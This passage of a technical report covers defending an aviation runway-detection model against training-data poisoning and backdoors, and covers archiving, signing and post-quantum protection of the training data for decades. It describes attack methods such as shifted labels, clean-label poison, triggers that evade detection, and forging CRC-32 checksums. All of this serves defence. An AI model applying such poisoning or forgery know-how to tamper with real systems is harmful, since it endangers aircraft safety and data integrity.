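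Object detectors also appear to be harder to poison than classifiers. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested earlier attacks that altered only the training data to make detectors miss objects. On two of three detectors, these attacks worked on 29% to 62% of objects. On the third, two variants of one attack worked on more than 97%, but the detector's ordinary accuracy score fell from 50.4 to 41.6 or lower, which a normal test would reveal. When the attacker could also change the training procedure, the attack worked on about 97% or more of objects on all three detectors and reduced the third detector's accuracy less. The computers that run the training therefore need protection at least as strong as the image archive's.

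Planners can reasonably assume that 250 poisoned images in the million are enough for an attack to succeed. This is probably pessimistic for the runway detector, but nobody has done the experiment that would justify a higher number.

### Experiments on landing pads and structures

*An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing* (Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes the deliberate poisoning of a model that recognises landing pads for drones and air taxis. The researchers extracted more than 5,000 images from videos taken by their own aircraft, used 60% of them for training, and added a small pattern to 30% of those training images. The trained model's accuracy was 96.4% on clean images and 73.3% on images with the pattern.

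This shows that a landing model can learn a backdoor, but it doesn't help estimate how few poisoned images would be enough. About 900 of some 3,000 training images carried the pattern, so an audit of a few dozen images would almost certainly have included some. Ahmari and colleagues also don't report how an unpoisoned model performed on the marked pads, so part of the drop might come from the pattern covering useful detail.

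CEA-List, a French research institute, has tested a physical trigger on a task closer to aircraft maintenance. Its paper *SHM* (2026) describes a neural network that uses sensors on a metal plate to estimate the position and size of defects. The researchers poisoned the network so that it would miss a real defect when an object was placed on the plate. The attack succeeded in over 80% of physical trials and over 90% of digital ones, while the network behaved normally on ordinary data. An airline using such a system could pass a damaged part as sound.

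### What a random audit catches

If 250 of the million images contain poison, the chance that a random audit of 3,000 includes at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{3000}\approx 53\%$$

If 0.025% of the images are poisoned, an auditor would have to draw about 12,000 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image, because $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-0.00025)\approx 11{,}980$. If reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned images they see, the auditor would have to draw about 24,000 to have the same chance of detecting one.

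Auditing each delivery separately works much better. Suppose the million images arrived in 50 deliveries of 20,000, and the developer checked 3,000 from each, as the first DQR requires. The samples would then contain 37 or 38 poisoned images on average, whether the attacker put all 250 in one delivery or spread them evenly. Reviewers who could recognise only about 8% of the poisoned images they saw would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

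Auditors can easily recognize a poisoned image if the attacker moved its labels by 40 pixels. They re-mark the corners themselves, so they will find the discrepancy even if they know nothing about the trigger. Clean-label poison leaves the labels correct, so a reviewer may see only an ordinary vehicle beside a runway, and even a very large audit could miss the poison.

### Outlier tests on internal activations

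When a model processes an image, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A poisoned image may look normal to a person but still produce unusual activations, because the model responds to the trigger as well as to the runway. The developer can search for this in four steps:

1. Train a trial model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run every training image through it and save the activations from one of the last layers.
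3. Divide the images into groups that should look similar to the model.
4. Within each group, look for a separate cluster or for images far from the average.

One version, known as spectral signatures, gives each image a score

$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the image's list of activations, $\bar h$ is the group's average, and $v$ is the direction in which the group's activations vary most. If the trigger causes most of that variation, the poisoned images have the highest scores. Another version, activation clustering, sorts the images into clusters and treats an unexpected small cluster as suspicious.

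NIST reports that outlier tests on activations have been effective for convolutional networks, a common type of vision model. The tests work better when the attacker has poisoned a relatively large share of the data, so the developer should run them separately on each delivery and each runway. The 250 poisoned images are 0.025% of the whole dataset, but 1.25% of one delivery and 25% of the images of one runway if the attacker put them all there.

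People should examine the flagged images before anyone deletes them, because some will be rare but valid. Trusted examples could help them decide which to delete. *SCR* (2026) describes a method for detecting poisoned samples that assumes the developer has a small set of labelled images known to be clean. For the runway detector, the developer's own staff could photograph a few runways and store those images separately from the supplier's.

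### STRIP and other consistency checks

In STRIP, the test that EASA gives as an example, the tester blends a suspect image with many different clean images and watches the model's answers. Blending normally makes the answers vary, because it hides parts of the original scene. If the answer hardly changes, a trigger may be forcing it. For a classifier, the tester measures the variation with entropy:

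$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_c p_{n,c}\log_2 p_{n,c}$$

Here $N$ is the number of blended copies, and $p_{n,c}$ is the model's confidence in class $c$ for copy $n$. If the model's confidence is evenly split between two classes on every copy, $H$ is 1 bit. If the model assigns 99% confidence to one class every time, $H$ is 0.08 bits, and the tester should examine the image.

STRIP checks whether an image contains a trigger, so running it on clean test images reveals nothing about a backdoor. To use STRIP before entry into service, the developer has to run it on data that might contain the trigger, most obviously the training images. If the training set has a million clean images and 250 poisoned ones, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of clean images would flag about 10,000 of them. Even if STRIP also caught all 250 poisoned images, only about one in 41 flagged images would be poisoned.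 Reviewing every flagged image at 30 seconds each would take about 85 hours, which is practical for a safety-related system.

The runway detector needs a modified version of the test because it outputs corner positions, not class probabilities. The tester could blend each image with pictures of open countryside and measure how far the predicted corners move. Blending in images of other approaches would add a second runway and confuse the result. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) reports that runtime checks for object detectors use the same principle, because triggered detections often persist when the image is disturbed.

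A clear, close runway might also produce steady corners, so the developer should set separate thresholds for different distances. STRIP will miss a trigger that the blending destroys.

### Searching the model for a trigger

Trigger search works on the trained model and needs no poisoned images. Neural Cleanse, which NIST describes as the first method of this kind, looks for the smallest pattern for each class that makes a classifier assign many different images to that class. If the pattern for one class is far smaller than the others, the model may contain a backdoor targeting that class.

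For the runway detector, the software could search for the smallest patch that makes runways disappear or moves their corners by more than 5 pixels. Adapting the search to a detector is not routine. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that common classifier defences assume a single label per image, which does not hold for detectors. It also finds that ODSCAN, a trigger search made for detectors, fails when the attack doesn't target a particular class of object. This failure may matter less for a model whose only class is "runway", but a search for class changes wouldn't find a shifted corner.

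Even if the search finds a pattern that fools the model, the model may not be poisoned, because clean vision models can have such patterns too. The developer can run the same search on a model trained without the suspect delivery. If only the model trained with the delivery reacts strongly to a small patch, the delivery needs investigation. NIST cites work showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features unless the defender makes assumptions about the attack, so no general-purpose search can be guaranteed to find every backdoor.

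### Tracing an error to its source

Influence tracing estimates which training images contributed most to a wrong answer. Influence functions do this by estimating mathematically how the answer would change if an image were removed from the training data. Testing this directly would mean retraining the model without each image in turn, which would take a million training runs for a million images. NIST describes a related technique, poison forensics, that traces an attack found in service back to the malicious training samples.

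These methods depend on someone noticing the wrong answer first, so they are more useful after an incident than before approval. Before approval, the developer can test each supplier by applying the confident-learning method described earlier with the data divided by supplier. A model trained without the survey company's images never learned that company's trigger, so its predictions should differ from any label that an attacker moved. With ten suppliers, the check takes ten extra training runs. Like the audit, it doesn't detect clean-label poison, and it works poorly if one labelling company marked every supplier's images.

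NIST also describes an older method that rejects a training sample if adding it lowers the model's accuracy. This is a poor defence against backdoors, since a well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's accuracy on normal inputs.

### Retraining on trusted data

If the developer suspects a backdoor but can't find the poisoned images, it can continue training the model on a small set of images known to be clean. Results for object detectors are mixed. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), the defender had a compromised detector and a clean training set about 5% the size of the original. The clean set contained 500 images for a dataset of everyday objects and 100 for one of traffic signs.

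After the best ordinary repair method, the attack still worked on a median of 94.5% of the everyday objects and 65.3% of the traffic signs. Dunnett and colleagues' method searches for small image changes that make the detector misclassify or miss objects, then trains it to detect them correctly despite those changes. This cut the medians to 16.3% and 3.7%. With only a quarter of the clean images, the medians rose to 26.9% and 10.8%.

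These are large improvements, but a landing aid that still responds to one trigger in six isn't repaired. The method also reduced ordinary accuracy by up to a tenth, and it doesn't address ghost objects. While the detector is still in development, it is safer to discard the suspect delivery and retrain from scratch. Removing poison from a model already in service raises further questions about approval.

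### Voting by separately trained models

The defences so far try to find or remove poison. Certified voting instead limits how much a given amount of poison can change the answer. Deep Partition Aggregation, one of the certified defences that NIST lists, works as follows:

1. Divide the training images into separate partitions, so that each image belongs to exactly one.
2. Train one model on each partition, with no sharing of data between models.
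3. Show a new image to all the models and take the answer with the most votes.
4. Use the margin of the vote to calculate how many altered training images the answer could survive.

An altered image can corrupt only the model trained on its partition. In the worst case, that model switches from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the margin by two votes. If the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer survives about

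$$r=\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

altered images. Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that a runway is present. Then $r$ is 13. Twelve altered images could reduce the vote to 26 to 24, and a thirteenth could produce a tie, so the answer survives 13 only if the tie-breaking rule favours it. That is far fewer than the assumed 250.

The calculation assumes that an altered image stays in the same partition. If software assigns images by a hash of their contents, altering one image can move it to another partition, affecting two votes. The developer can avoid this by assigning images by serial number.

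The winning answer would need a lead of about 500 votes to guarantee that 250 altered images could not change it. That requires at least 500 models, each trained on 2,000 images or fewer, and with only 500 models, all of them would have to agree. Training on so few images would probably make the models much less accurate.

Partitioning by delivery fits the threat better. If each of the 50 models is trained on one delivery of 20,000 images, a corrupt supplier controls one vote per delivery, however many images it alters. A vote of 38 to 12 would then have the same result even if 12 deliveries were wholly poisoned. But each model is trained on only 20 runways, so its answers will be less reliable. The certificate guarantees only that poison couldn't have changed the result, which may still be wrong. It also offers no protection against someone who can alter every partition, such as an archive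 administrator.

Corner positions need a different rule because 50 models will rarely give exactly the same number. The developer could use the median of each coordinate. If fewer than half the models are corrupt, the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted models' estimates, but that range may still be too wide for landing.

Running 50 models in flight would also multiply the computing load and the assurance work. The runway detector's developer could instead fly a single model and use the 50 on the ground to flag training images whose labels differ from the predictions of most models not trained on them. The certificate would not cover the single model, but the developer would have another way to find poisoned deliveries.

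### Attackers who know the defence

Published detection rates usually come from attacks that already existed when the researchers designed the defence. NIST reports that activation clustering and spectral signatures were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Attackers have also varied the trigger's position in the image, which undermines searches that assume a fixed location. They have also built backdoors that survive retraining of a model's last few layers on clean data.

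A defence can also be less effective on a different type of model. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that defences which work well on convolutional networks perform significantly worse on vision transformers, a newer design. A developer that changes its model's architecture therefore can't assume that its old poisoning tests still work.

Defences against evasion, where the attacker alters the input in service, also have a poor record. NIST describes one study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Certified voting is different because its limit holds for any attack that alters no more than the stated number of images, though an attacker who alters more can still succeed.

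To verify its controls under objective IS-03, the developer can ask an independent team that knows the defences to plant backdoors in an isolated copy of the archive. The team should include clean-label poison and vary the number of poisoned images. If the team plants ten backdoors and the developer finds them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. This figure applies only to attacks like those the team tried.

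### How likely poisoning is in aviation

Aviation developers have good reasons to think poisoning is unlikely. They collect much of their data themselves or buy it under contract, and they check it. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) states that poisoning curated datasets for supervised learning might be difficult, but that uncurated data is an easy target. NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs control over training.

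The real cases NIST describes also differ from a certified aircraft system because the targeted systems kept learning from new submissions, which EASA does not accept in aviation. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and attackers submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal.

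An attacker also has simpler options, such as projecting a false image. To use a backdoor in the runway detector, someone must poison the data, wait for approval and then place the trigger beside a runway. An attacker who projects an image only has to set up the projection beside a runway, and needs no help from inside the company.

These arguments are strong for attacks by outsiders but much weaker for attacks by people who already have access. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) studies an attacker who is only one of several data suppliers and controls a single class of images. It treats this as a practical threat, either from the supplier or from someone who hijacks the supplier's storage. The survey company's 20,000 images are 2% of the runway detector's data, more than twice the share at which attack success levelled off in *CIS-BA*. Curating the data keeps outsiders out but makes the developer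 rely heavily on a few suppliers.

NSA warns that developers must protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives. It also recommends asking suppliers of datasets and pretrained models to certify formally that their products contain no known compromised data. Such a certificate is useful in a contract, but a supplier can sign it honestly without knowing that an employee tampered with the product. Pretrained models need particular attention because they bring in the influence of outside data. Ahmari and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and a developer that does the same for its runway detector no longer has a fully closed dataset.

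Course, La Coss and colleagues found in *Independent Large Language Model (LLM) Perspectives on the Top Ten Cybersecurity Issues* that aviation experts gave priority to supply chains and to the trusted links between cloud services and aircraft. The ranking covers cybersecurity in general, so it supports concern about supplier access more than any particular estimate for poisoning.

Poisoning by an outsider therefore seems unlikely for the runway detector, while poisoning by a supplier or insider is plausible enough to need a defence. Nobody has the data to put a probability on it. The developer should start with measures that also catch honest mistakes, such as auditing every delivery and testing each supplier's labels with a model trained on the other suppliers' images. Activation tests and a modified STRIP can then direct reviewers to suspicious images that have correct labels. If these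 checks leave serious doubt about a delivery, the developer should exclude it, since losing 20,000 images does less harm than approving a backdoored model for 300 aircraft.

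## Storing, signing and versioning data for decades

After accepting a delivery of images, the developer has to keep them unchanged and readable for longer than most storage hardware lasts. The runway detector flies for 20 years, and in year 19 an investigator may ask for the exact images used to train a model before the first flight. EASA's archiving objective covers both the data and the tools, but the developer has to choose the method.

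### Checksums, hashes and signatures

CRC-32, a common checksum, gives every file one of $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If a failing disk scrambles a file at random, the damaged version has roughly a one in four billion chance of having the same checksum as the original, so CRC-32 is good enough for detecting accidental damage.

CRC-32 does not protect data against an attacker. It uses simple arithmetic, so someone who alters a runway label can calculate four extra bytes that restore the original checksum and hide them in a comment field. The attacker could also find the bytes by guessing, since trying all 4.3 billion possible values at a million guesses a second takes about 72 minutes.

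A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that matches the hash of an existing one. Guessing would take about $2^{256}$ attempts. A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because it can vary both an innocent image and a doctored one until a version of each has the same hash, then swap them after the developer has accepted the innocent one. This takes about $2^{128}$ attempts, which is still impractical. Researchers have produced different files with the same hash for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so an archive shouldn't depend on either.

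Even a strong hash does not protect an image if the attacker can replace the stored hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

| Method | Size | Random damage | Attacker who can edit the file | Attacker who can also edit the stored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRC-32 checksum | 4 bytes | Misses about 1 in 4 billion | Can forge it | Can forge it |
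| SHA-256 hash | 32 bytes | Misses practically nothing | Cannot match it | Can recompute it |
| Signature on the hash | 64 bytes to tens of kilobytes | Misses practically nothing | Cannot match it | Needs the private key or a way to break the algorithm |

### A hash tree for a million images

The developer could sign every image separately, but a pile of valid signatures wouldn't reveal that someone had removed 500 winter images along with their signatures. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, covers the whole set with one signature. The software builds it like this:

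1. Hash each image, its label and its record of origin, then hash those three results together. The outcome is the image's leaf.
2. Join the leaves in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Join and hash the results in pairs again, until a single hash remains. This is the root.
4. Sign the root together with the version name and the number of images.

For four images with leaves $h_A$ to $h_D$, the root is

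$$R = H\big(H(h_A\,\|\,h_B)\,\|\,H(h_C\,\|\,h_D)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. An auditor who wants to check image C computes $h_C$ from the files, joins it to $h_D$, hashes the pair, joins the result to the hash of the A and B pair, and hashes again. If the answer equals the signed root, image C belongs to the set. The auditor needed only two hashes from the developer and never saw the other three images.

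Twenty doublings give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ leaves, enough for the detector's million images, with filler values in the rest. The proof for one image is therefore 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. Without the tree, the auditor would need the full 32 MB list of a million hashes. The software should also prefix leaves and joined pairs with different markers before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a joined pair as an image.

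Correcting one label changes only that image's leaf and the 20 hashes above it. Two sites can also use the tree to find a difference between their copies. They compare roots, then the two halves of the tree, then the halves of whichever half differs, and so on, reaching a single altered image after 20 steps. Each site must first recompute its hashes from the files on its disks, because comparing hashes saved years ago would miss any image that has decayed since.

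### Provenance logs and divided control

A signed root fixes one version of the dataset but gives no history. The signed, add-only record on NSA's list of practices supplies that. When someone permanently resizes, crops or flips an image, the agency wants the result stored as a new entry with the change documented, and the person who made a revision should sign it. The log for the hazy frame from the start of the pipeline might look like this:

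| Entry | Event | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original frame arrives, with its flight, camera and calibration | Intake engineer |
| 2 | First label | Labelling company |
| 3 | Audit moves one corner by 6 pixels | Reviewer |
| 4 | Script version 4.1 halves the width | Pipeline engineer |
| 5 | Frame enters the training set of release 3 | Data manager |

Every entry also contains the hash of the one before it, so a change to entry 3 breaks the link to entry 4. An administrator could still delete the newest entries or, with enough stolen keys, rebuild the chain. The developer can limit this by sending the latest hash each week to someone outside the company, such as an airline. Nobody could then rewrite more than the last week of entries without contradicting a hash held outside the company.

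The NSA also suggests content credentials, which are signed records of an image's origin and edits that travel with the file. If the recorder on the survey aircraft attached them, the signed record would begin before the survey company's staff handled the images. The agency cautions that the credentials alone cannot establish that the content is true.

The earlier rule that nobody should control both a piece of data and its check also applies to the archive. Storage administrators can move files but not sign releases, and the data managers who sign releases cannot delete files. A hardware device can hold the signing key and require any two of five named people to approve each signature. A dishonest employee then can't sign alone, and the developer can still sign after three of the five have left.

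A second signature adds little if the second person only clicks "approve". The software should show both signers a list of what has changed since the last release. If the team meant to correct 200 labels and the list shows 206, somebody has to explain the other six.

### Why a synchronised copy is not a backup

Software that keeps two copies synchronised repeats every change, including mistakes. If an engineer accidentally deletes 5,000 images from the main archive, the other copy may lose them seconds later.

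An FAA outage illustrates the danger. Late on 10 January 2023, the agency's Notice to Air Missions system, which gives flight crews safety information, became unreliable. Nolen (2023), in *Statement Of Billy Nolen, Acting Administrator Federal Aviation Administration*, told a Senate committee that technicians tried switching to a backup database. By early morning the system seemed to be working again, but formatting problems persisted, and managers ordered a rebuild of the databases. Nolen stopped all US departures at about 7:15 a.m. and lifted the order at 9:07. The National Archives (2023) cited a news report that the stop disrupted more than 11,000 flights.

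On the day of the outage, the FAA (2023) traced it to a damaged database file. Its preliminary review, published eight days later, found that contractors had unintentionally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between the live database and the backup, and found no evidence of an attack. According to Nolen, the FAA introduced a synchronisation delay so that bad data in one database cannot affect the backup, and it now requires more than one person to be present when anyone works on the database. The delay suggests that the connection between the databases was involved, but these accounts don't explain exactly how the fault affected both.

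The FAA moved the notice system to the cloud in April 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Moving to the cloud doesn't remove this risk, because cloud services synchronise copies too.

A delay helps only if somebody notices the damage before the delay ends. A day may be enough for a notice system that thousands of people use every hour, but a training image may go unopened for a year. The runway detector therefore needs copies that no automatic process ever overwrites. Keeping such copies is easier here than it would be for the FAA, because accepted images never change and corrections are added as new files.

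Three copies of the data would be a sensible minimum. Engineers use the first every day. The second is at another site, with a storage service that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. The third is offline, for example on tapes in a safe, where neither a synchronisation fault nor an intruder on the network can reach it. Different people should control each copy.

The offline copy can become unreadable without anyone noticing, so once a year staff should restore it to an empty machine, recompute the root and start a training run from it. Reading 3 TB at 200 MB a second takes a little over four hours.

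### How often stored data goes bad

Disk manufacturers quote a rate of unreadable bits, and one per $10^{15}$ bits read is a typical figure for better drives. A 3 TB copy holds $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ bits. If all three copies are on disks and the developer reads each one completely every year for 20 years, the expected number of errors is

$$3 \times 20 \times \frac{2.4 \times 10^{13}}{10^{15}} \approx 1.4$$

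If the errors are independent, there is about a 76% chance of at least one error. An error does little harm as long as another copy is good, because the developer replaces the damaged image. Over the 20 years, the chance that the same image is unreadable in two copies at the same yearly check is about one in 29 million.

That last figure greatly understates the risk, because the manufacturer's rate covers only errors that the drive detects and reports. In silent corruption, the drive returns wrong data without reporting an error, and only a check against a hash or checksum reveals it.

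*An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram et al., 2008) covers 1.53 million drives over 41 months and reports more than 400,000 blocks that didn't match their checksums. Over 17 months, about 0.66% of the cheaper "nearline" drives had at least one such block, against 0.06% of enterprise drives. If each of the detector's copies fills one disk for 20 years and these rates stay constant, the expected number of affected disks is about 0.28 with nearline drives and 0.03 with enterprise drives.

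A smaller check at the physics laboratory CERN gave a worse result. Panzer-Steindel (2007), in *Data integrity*, reported 22 corrupted files among 33,700 totalling 8.7 TB. At that rate, a 3 TB copy would contain seven or eight corrupted files, whereas the manufacturer's rate predicts 0.024 unreadable bits in one complete read.

Both studies are old, and newer hardware may behave better or worse. The most useful finding for an archive is from Bairavasundaram and colleagues, who found that corruption on different disks in the same storage system was not independent, perhaps because the disks shared a controller or a firmware fault. Three copies on identical hardware can therefore fail together. The developer should buy different makes of hardware for different sites and check every file against the signed tree, even when the drive reports no error.

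### Renewing media and keeping old files readable

Disks wear out, so a developer might replace them every five years and move the data to new disks three times in 20 years. Tapes can last longer, but tape drives usually read only one or two earlier generations of tape, so even a tape in perfect condition is useless if nobody can find a working drive that reads it.

Each move can also damage the data, as happened with the transfer in the first table of accidents that cut off the ends of files. The developer should check the old copy against the signed root, make the new copy, check that too, and only then retire the old one. Moving the three copies a few weeks apart prevents a bug in the copying software from damaging them all.

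Files can become unreadable even when every bit survives. If the survey camera records in its maker's own format and the maker closes in year eight, the developer may have no software that opens the originals. The developer can guard against this by converting each image at intake to a documented, lossless format and keeping both versions. An engineer in 2045 can use a few test images with known pixel values to check whether a newly written decoder works. It is also easy to forget that some tools must contact a vendor's licence server before they start, and that encrypted copies can't be read without their keys.

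### Versions of labels, code and tools

To rebuild a training set, an engineer needs to know which labels, scripts and software went with which images. The developer can record this in a manifest, a short signed file for each release that contains:

- the root of the image tree and the version of the labels
- the lists that assign each image to the training, validation or test set
- the hash of every script, library and compiler
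- the training settings, including the starting values for random numbers
- the type of computer that ran the training.

A change to any item creates a new release, and the old manifest stays in the archive. A complete set of labels, at 100 bytes each, takes up only 100 MB, so the developer can keep 50 full versions in 5 GB instead of reconstructing old ones from a chain of edits.

Images and tools are harder to preserve. Two versions of the same image library may round pixel values differently when they resize a frame. The resized images look identical but have different hashes, so the developer's yearly rebuild of 1,000 images fails. Archiving the original library helps if it still runs. Storing the resized images as well is an inexpensive safeguard.

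Git, the usual version-control program for source code, long identified files by SHA-1 hashes. A developer with an older repository should therefore add a SHA-256 hash of each release to the manifest.

It is probably unrealistic to expect retraining to reproduce a model's exact weights after 20 years. The graphics processors that trained the original model will no longer be available, and their successors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the weights slightly. A realistic aim is to rebuild the training set exactly, keep the original weights, and show that retraining on newer computers produces a model with equivalent performance.

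### How long to keep the data

EU design rules tie record-keeping to continued airworthiness, so how long records must be kept depends on how long the aircraft stay in service. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after placing a system on the market. It does not apply directly to the detector, and ten years would cover only half of the detector's service life.

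A practical rule would be to keep the data used to develop each model until no aircraft uses that model or any later model built from it, and then for as long as accident investigations and legal claims remain possible. If the developer starts each new model from the weights of the previous one, this rule would require keeping the first dataset at least until the whole fleet retires.

Deleting records too early can break the law, even if the deletion is accidental. After the 2023 outage, the National Archives wrote to the FAA about a "potential unauthorized disposition" of federal records because contractors had deleted files. The duty to preserve federal records applies to US government agencies, but a manufacturer that loses its certification data could face similar questions from its own regulator.

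### Deleting personal data from a signed set

Other laws may require deletion. Images of an airport can show a worker's face or a number plate, and a recording of an approach can identify the crew. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can have their personal data erased in some circumstances. One exception covers data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation, so the developer should settle with its lawyers in advance which images qualify.

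The best protection is to collect less personal data. If staff blur faces and number plates in images before the developer builds the tree, nobody has to remove those images later. The log can identify annotators by number, with their names in a separate file.

When the developer does have to delete an image, the hash tree allows this without invalidating the rest. Staff remove the image, its label and its record but keep its 32-byte leaf. The root still matches its signature, and the developer can still prove that each of the other 999,999 images belongs to the set. A new signed log entry records the date, the legal reason and the person who approved the deletion. NSA also accepts that even an append-only database may need to have old material deleted.

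A plain hash can leak short pieces of information, because anyone with a staff list could hash every name on it and look for a match. To prevent this, the software should add a secret random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value when the record is deleted.

Staff can't easily erase one image from the middle of an offline tape, so the developer can encrypt each recording with its own key and delete a recording by destroying its key. At 32 bytes each, the keys for 438,000 approaches a year take up 14 MB. The keys need backups too, but these should expire after, say, 30 days, because a recording can still be decrypted while any backup holds its key.

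Deletion still has a drawback for safety. After an image is deleted, nobody can rebuild the original training set exactly, and removing test images can change a measured failure rate. The developer should recount the images in each ODD cell and repeat any affected test.

### Disposal

Most disposal happens long before the detector retires, because every media renewal leaves behind old disks with a full copy of the data. NSA lists three ways to clear a drive: destroying its encryption key, erasing its memory blocks, or overwriting the data. For choosing among them, it refers readers to the NIST guideline SP 800-88. Overwriting is a poor choice for solid-state drives, which keep spare blocks that ordinary software can't reach. Destroying the key works only if all the data on the drive was encrypted and no copy of the key survives.

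When the last aircraft retires and the retention period ends, the developer also has to collect or destroy the copies held by cloud providers, labelling companies and auditors. It can keep the signed roots, manifests and disposal record indefinitely. They take up little space and would let someone identify a stray copy of the dataset that turned up later.

### How signatures age

A valid signature can become unreliable over time. The certificate that links the key to a person expires, usually within a few years. Someone may also steal the private key, or researchers may find a way to forge signatures made with the algorithm.

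In each case, the signature alone doesn't prove when it was made. Suppose a thief steals the signing key in 2034. Signatures that the data manager made in 2027 are still genuine, but the thief can sign an altered dataset and date it 2027. A trusted timestamp helps to distinguish the genuine signatures from the forged one. The developer sends the hash of the signature to an independent service, which adds the current time and signs the result, so the thief can't obtain a timestamp from 2027.

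PKI Atlas' *Post-Quantum Migration* applies the same reasoning to signature algorithms that are later broken. An attacker who breaks an algorithm in 2042 would also have to rewrite the timestamp record to forge a signature from 2026. The guide calls this only a partial defence, partly because auditors in 2042 will still need to validate the old signature, and their software may no longer accept its algorithm. It recommends putting two signatures on each item, one conventional and one designed to resist quantum computers.

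The timestamp is itself a signature and ages in the same way, so the developer has to renew it while the old one is still sound. Two kinds of renewal are possible:

- If the signature algorithm is weakening, the developer gets a new timestamp, made with a stronger algorithm, over the old signature and the old timestamp together. Nobody has to read the images.
- If the hash function is weakening, a new timestamp over old hashes is worthless, because an attacker may soon be able to produce a different image with the same hash. The developer has to read all 3 TB again and build a new tree with a stronger function.

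Signatures must be renewed before their algorithm is broken, because afterwards nobody can tell whether an old signature is genuine. The developer should therefore review its algorithms every year and renew signatures early. It can also give a printed copy of the root hash, which is 64 letters and digits long, to its regulator and a few airlines. Anyone can then check the archive against the printed copy without relying on a signature algorithm, as long as the hash function remains secure.

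### Signatures that resist quantum computers

The most common signature algorithms, RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum attack, so the hash tree should remain secure and only the signature on its root needs replacing.

NIST published three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM sets up encryption keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA produce signatures. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Its signatures are larger and slower to make, which matters for a website that signs thousands of messages a second but hardly at all for an archive that signs one root per release. Signing each root with both algorithms would protect the archive if one of them failed, because they use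 different mathematics.

NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list shows that it is also drafting smaller versions of SLH-DSA for keys that make a limited number of signatures, which would suit an archive. The IETF's *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* warns that the switch to post-quantum algorithms may require significant redesign of protocols. In an archive, the problem is more likely to be small, such as a database field with room for a 64-byte signature when the new one needs several thousand bytes.

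*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's approach to the switch in October. NIST planned to discourage the older algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, with a deadline at the end of 2031 for signatures on certain important federal systems (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). That timetable already looked too slow five weeks later.

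### The discoveries of late 2026

On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) told the owners of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography, partly because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement the same day, US agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

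The next day, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They expect no immediate threat to the public, but both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of in several years. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice cryptography papers that Anthropic published on 30 November, which outside cryptographers judged no threat to cryptography in use.

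None of these bodies has named the algorithms or disclosed how much computing power an attack needs, whether it requires a quantum computer, or when the companies found the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

The best public clue is NSA's advice itself. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) notes that the agency told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, but did not single out RSA. He infers that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the widely used P-256 and Ed25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because NSA mentioned no leap in quantum hardware. Soghoian reports that Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing, was more cautious and advised people to assume that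 RSA is affected too. Valsorda's reading fits the published advice well but remains an inference. A developer can avoid choosing between the two views by replacing both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures.

### What the discoveries mean for old archives

If a developer signed its first 200,000 images with P-256 in 2022, that signature still verifies today. But if Valsorda is right, a signature forged last month would verify equally well. It is harder to establish when forgery first became possible because the companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", and no outsider can rule out that someone else found them earlier. A timestamp from 2022 adds little assurance if the timestamp service used the same kind of key.

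The hashes are probably still sound. SLH-DSA is built from standard hash functions, including SHA-256, and the companies report that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. That would be unlikely if SHA-256 were seriously broken.

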